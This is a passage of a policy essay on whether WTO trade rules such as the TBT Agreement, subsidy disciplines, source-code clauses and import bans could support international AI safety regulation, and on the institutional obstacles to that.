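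In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, the trade lawyer Milena da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) favours a larger role for the TBT Agreement, arguing that most other organizations offer only principles on AI, whereas the WTO has binding rules and a way to enforce them. The WTO could use existing standards. A joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had published 31 on AI by August 2024 and was working on 36 more. The WTO's deputy head, Jean-Marie Paugam, promoted the trading system's role in AI standards at a summit in Seoul in December 2025 (WTO, 2025).

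The weakness of this route is that the TBT Agreement sets rules for how governments regulate but doesn't require them to do so. Northland breaks no WTO rule by having no AI safety law. A weak international standard could also discourage a stricter law, because a government that goes further may have to explain why the standard doesn't meet its aims. A 2002 ruling on sardine labelling reduces that risk, because the WTO's appeal judges put the burden of proof on the complaining government.

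The TBT Agreement also covers only goods. A robot is a good, but a chatbot that people use through a website is generally a service, and the WTO has much thinner rules on standards for services. Benifei (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, a discussion paper for parliamentarians meeting in Yaoundé, describes AI as affecting goods, services and data flows together. A South Korean trade official, 고 (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, adds that the agreement is based on the assumption that products stay the same. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to show that the systems meet its requirements. A toaster stays the same after it passes a safety test, but a developer may change an AI model several times within months of testing it.

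Members already use the WTO to question one another's AI laws. A government normally sends a draft product regulation to the TBT Committee and gives others 60 days to comment. Others can then raise a "specific trade concern", a complaint for discussion rather than a lawsuit. DevelopmentAid reports that members have raised 80 such concerns about AI. The count measures how often AI regulations have worried exporters, not whether they made anyone safer. Still, these exchanges may help officials drafting safety laws learn what other countries require and why foreign companies might struggle to comply.

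### Trade bans that enforce an outside scheme

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a much more demanding system. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies, that adopted and enforced them. A certified country might require licences for training any model above a set amount of computation, for the companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Participating countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country AI chips.

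The WTO would not write or check the safety standards, and its members would only have to tolerate the plan's trade bans. A country might also have to put the bans into its own law before it could be certified. Most treaties rely on some government choosing to punish a violator, and each government would rather leave that to others. Under this plan, the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that if a major market left, others might follow.

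Suppose certification would cost Northland's industry $1 billion a year. If only Southland banned uncertified AI, Northland would lose $100 million in exports and would have no reason to join. If countries that buy $5 billion of Northland's AI products imposed the same ban, joining would cost less than staying out. The scheme therefore needs a critical mass of importing countries, which would be hard to reach without the United States, the European Union or China.

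Trager and colleagues believe the bans could be lawful. WTO rules allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. A panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a ban that enforced internationally agreed standards would probably pass if it reduced the risk.

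The shrimp dispute of the 1990s suggests that certifying countries for AI safety might not be so easy. The United States certified countries and turned away shrimp from uncertified ones, even if the boat had used a turtle-safe net. The WTO's appeal judges objected to this. The United States then relaxed its rules to accept foreign programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, as well as shrimp from boats with safe nets. The judges upheld the revised ban in 2001. An AI scheme might likewise need an exception for careful developers in uncertified countries, but that exception would give those countries' governments less reason to seek certification.

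Governments would probably also object to being put on a list of countries with unsafe AI. China made a similar objection about cybersecurity in the WTO's services council, where it urged the European Union to delete or substantially revise rules that would identify "countries with cybersecurity concerns" and "high-risk suppliers", according to Third World Network.

The import ban would be very hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether a model from an uncertified country was used to help design a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products.

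American export controls have run into the same problem. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how the United States began by restricting chip exports in 2022. In January 2025 it issued a framework that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration rescinded that framework but kept the legal power it was based on. When the government later restricted foreigners' access to certain models, the company that ran them couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

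### Why customs codes don't identify AI chips

A chip has to cross a border physically, but its customs code is a poor guide to what it can do. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers, including both the chip in a washing machine and one that trains AI models. AI accelerators often arrive mounted on a circuit board or inside a server. Customs services then usually classify them as computer parts or computers, the same categories they use for gaming graphics cards and ordinary office computers.

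These codes depend very little on how fast a product calculates. American export controls instead use performance thresholds, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. Trade negotiators could write a similar threshold into an ex-out, and customs officers could check a chip's model number against the manufacturer's specifications. The American chip tariff of January 2026 already uses similar technical limits.

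But a manufacturer can design a chip that falls just below the limit, as Nvidia did for Chinese customers after the first American controls. Buyers can also combine many weaker chips or rent computing abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls assume governments can prevent these workarounds and check who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do either.

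### Source code and safety audits

Some trade agreements may make AI systems harder to inspect. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, generally bars a government from demanding a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale. Software companies want such clauses because they fear officials will pass their secrets to local competitors.

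Critics, including consumer groups, say regulators may need to look inside an AI system to find out whether it is biased or dangerous. Defenders point to the clause's exception, which lets a regulator or court require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding if it protects the code from disclosure. That should be enough after an accident. It is less clear that the exception allows routine audits of every system before release, or lets a regulator give the code to an independent auditor. Negotiators could fix both problems by writing these two uses into the exception.

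For the largest AI models, the dispute may matter less than either side thinks. Their behaviour depends heavily on their weights, which probably do not count as source code. Evaluators can also learn a lot by giving a model dangerous tasks and watching what it does. They are more likely to need the code to check how a developer trained a model or whether its monitoring software works.

The United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in the WTO's e-commerce talks in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies. The text that negotiators finished in July 2024 does not include such a rule.

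Azevedo reports that a database of trade agreements listed five with specific AI provisions in October 2024, most of which promote cooperation on trustworthy AI. The agreement between Britain and Singapore goes further than the others by covering algorithmic transparency and opportunities for joint testing. A duty to share test results would be a natural next step, but the parties would need to trust one another with information about dangerous capabilities.

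### A subsidy ban modelled on the fisheries agreement

A rule modelled on the 2022 Agreement's ban on subsidies for IUU fishing would forbid public support for an AI developer after a competent body found that the developer had broken safety rules.

Suppose Northland gives an AI company $300 million of free computing a year. Southland's regulator finds that the company sold a model in Southland without the safety tests its law requires. If the AI rule copied the fisheries procedure, Southland would notify Northland, consider its response and issue a final finding. Northland would then have to withhold the free computing for at least as long as Southland's penalty lasted.

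| Fisheries agreement | AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for fishing at sea | Grants, cheap loans or free computing | Current subsidy rules don't cover computing services |
| IUU fishing | Violation of a licensing or testing law | Countries have different laws or none |
| Finding by a coastal state, flag state or RFMO | Finding by a regulator where the developer sells or is based | No counterpart to an RFMO |
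| Loss of the subsidy | Loss of grants or free computing | Private investors may replace the money |
| Reports naming vessels | Reports naming developers | Commercial and military secrecy |

Members could solve the first problem by drafting the new rule to include computing, but the third is much harder. Coastal states and RFMOs get their authority over fishing from treaties, and there is no comparable treaty for AI. Southland can decide what companies may sell there, but Northland would dispute Southland's right to judge how a company trained a model in Northland. Northland's regulator could make the finding, but it would be acting against a company its own government was subsidizing. Several governments have institutes that test AI models, but these mostly advise and can't declare a developer in breach of the law.

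Even a valid finding might have little financial effect. The largest AI developers, unlike some high-seas fleets, rely mainly on investors and customers. If Northland's company spends $10 billion a year, losing $300 million in subsidies would cut its budget by 3 per cent. Northland could also buy the company's services at a market price, which would not be a subsidy. The ban would do much more harm to a start-up that relies on public computing, but a start-up is less likely to be training the most powerful models.

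Secrecy would often prevent a finding of a violation. A patrol crew can see a trawler, but an inspector who suspects an unlicensed training run needs data-centre records or a witness inside the company. A government could refuse to name companies that work on military projects and invoke the WTO's security exception if another member complained.

Northland can make its own grants conditional on safety without a treaty. An international ban would mainly help by stopping governments from dropping that condition to attract developers. It would work best among governments that already trusted one another's regulators.

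### The investment and e-commerce agreements

A new WTO rule on any of this would need the members' consent, and members have recently refused consent for much less sensitive agreements. The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement covers matters such as clearer procedures for foreign investors. Its 129 supporters asked again in Yaoundé to add it to the WTO's rulebook. According to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, Türkiye dropped its objection at the opening session, which left India as the only objector. Junio's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that 165 of the 166 members were in favour.

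Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* explains that India says adding such agreements could erode the WTO's founding principles and wants members to discuss legal safeguards first. India had circulated a paper on possible safeguards by October 2026, so its opposition may not be permanent. But an AI safety agreement would affect military power and industrial policy, so more than one government would probably object.

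In Yaoundé, 66 WTO members with about 70 per cent of world trade announced interim arrangements for applying the e-commerce agreement outside the WTO's rulebook once 45 of them had accepted it. The European Union and China take part, but the United States, India and Brazil do not. The agreement covers consumer protection, electronic payments and data protection, and bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between participants.

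By July the group had 67 members, and its legal status was in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan told the General Council it had no problem with the agreement's content, but objected that participants planned to use the WTO's staff, including for disputes, without consulting the other members. Okonjo-Iweala had agreed to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives governments' acceptances. She argued that international law allowed this and no WTO rule prevented it. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States said she had no authority to do so, while the European Union defended her.

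A group of governments could still write an AI safety treaty on its own. But if WTO members quarrel over who may receive the paperwork for a digital trade agreement, the group could not count on using the WTO's staff or dispute panels, so it would gain little by calling its treaty a WTO initiative.

### The lapse of the digital-duties moratorium

The promise not to tax electronic transmissions, which lapsed in March 2026, was simpler than any AI safety rule because it only required governments not to charge a duty. The United States wanted to make it permanent. Brazil wanted a short extension because AI and 3D printing might change digital trade unpredictably. IISD reports that a draft offered extensions of four to six years. Some developing countries tied the length of the extension to a separate moratorium on certain intellectual-property complaints, and the WTO reform programme also depended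 on a deal. Ministers failed to agree, and all three issues went back to Geneva unresolved.

The promise had lapsed once before, after the Seattle conference of 1999, and ministers restored it two years later. This time, the General Council had still not restored it by October, according to McLoone. Digital Watch notes that the lapse allows governments to introduce tariffs unless another trade agreement forbids them, but does not impose any automatically.

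Brazil's argument for a short extension would apply even more strongly to AI safety. A government that can't predict what AI systems will do in five years has good reason to want rules that expire or come up for review. But at the WTO, an expiry date also gives every member a chance to block renewal.

### The case for using the WTO anyway

The WTO's most obvious advantage is its wide membership, which includes the United States and China as well as many countries that will use AI systems without building any. Members are used to sending one another draft regulations and answering questions about them, and an AI agreement could use that habit. But many governments fail to report their subsidies, and they may be just as reluctant to report dangerous AI projects. The WTO also has dispute panels, but a large country can block their rulings by appealing.

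WTO members took more than 20 years to reach a partial agreement on fishing subsidies, while developers replace their best AI models within months. An AI safety treaty could refer to standards that technical experts update, as the TBT Agreement does. That would keep the treaty current after members had agreed on it, but it wouldn't help them agree sooner.

A more basic difficulty is that WTO rules exist mainly to open trade. A panel therefore asks whether a safety law restricts imports too much, and has no general power to ask whether the law protects people enough. The 2022 Agreement has an environmental purpose, but it works by limiting subsidies, a subject that trade officials already understood. They have no similar experience of deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

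They also have little time to acquire it. In October 2026 several small delegations complained that the WTO was holding too many meetings on reform. In November, according to the WTO, Okonjo-Iweala listed subjects on which people wanted concrete results. The list included food security, oceans, jobs and services, but not AI.

Governments have mostly discussed AI safety outside the WTO. They have held a series of international summits, beginning at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and several of their safety institutes compare testing methods through an international network. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, has gone further by adopting a binding convention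 on AI. Azevedo lists the United States, Britain and the European Union among its first ten signatories, but China is not one of them. If any of these forums produces detailed safety standards, WTO members will probably have to deal with them when a government first uses one to keep out a foreign product.
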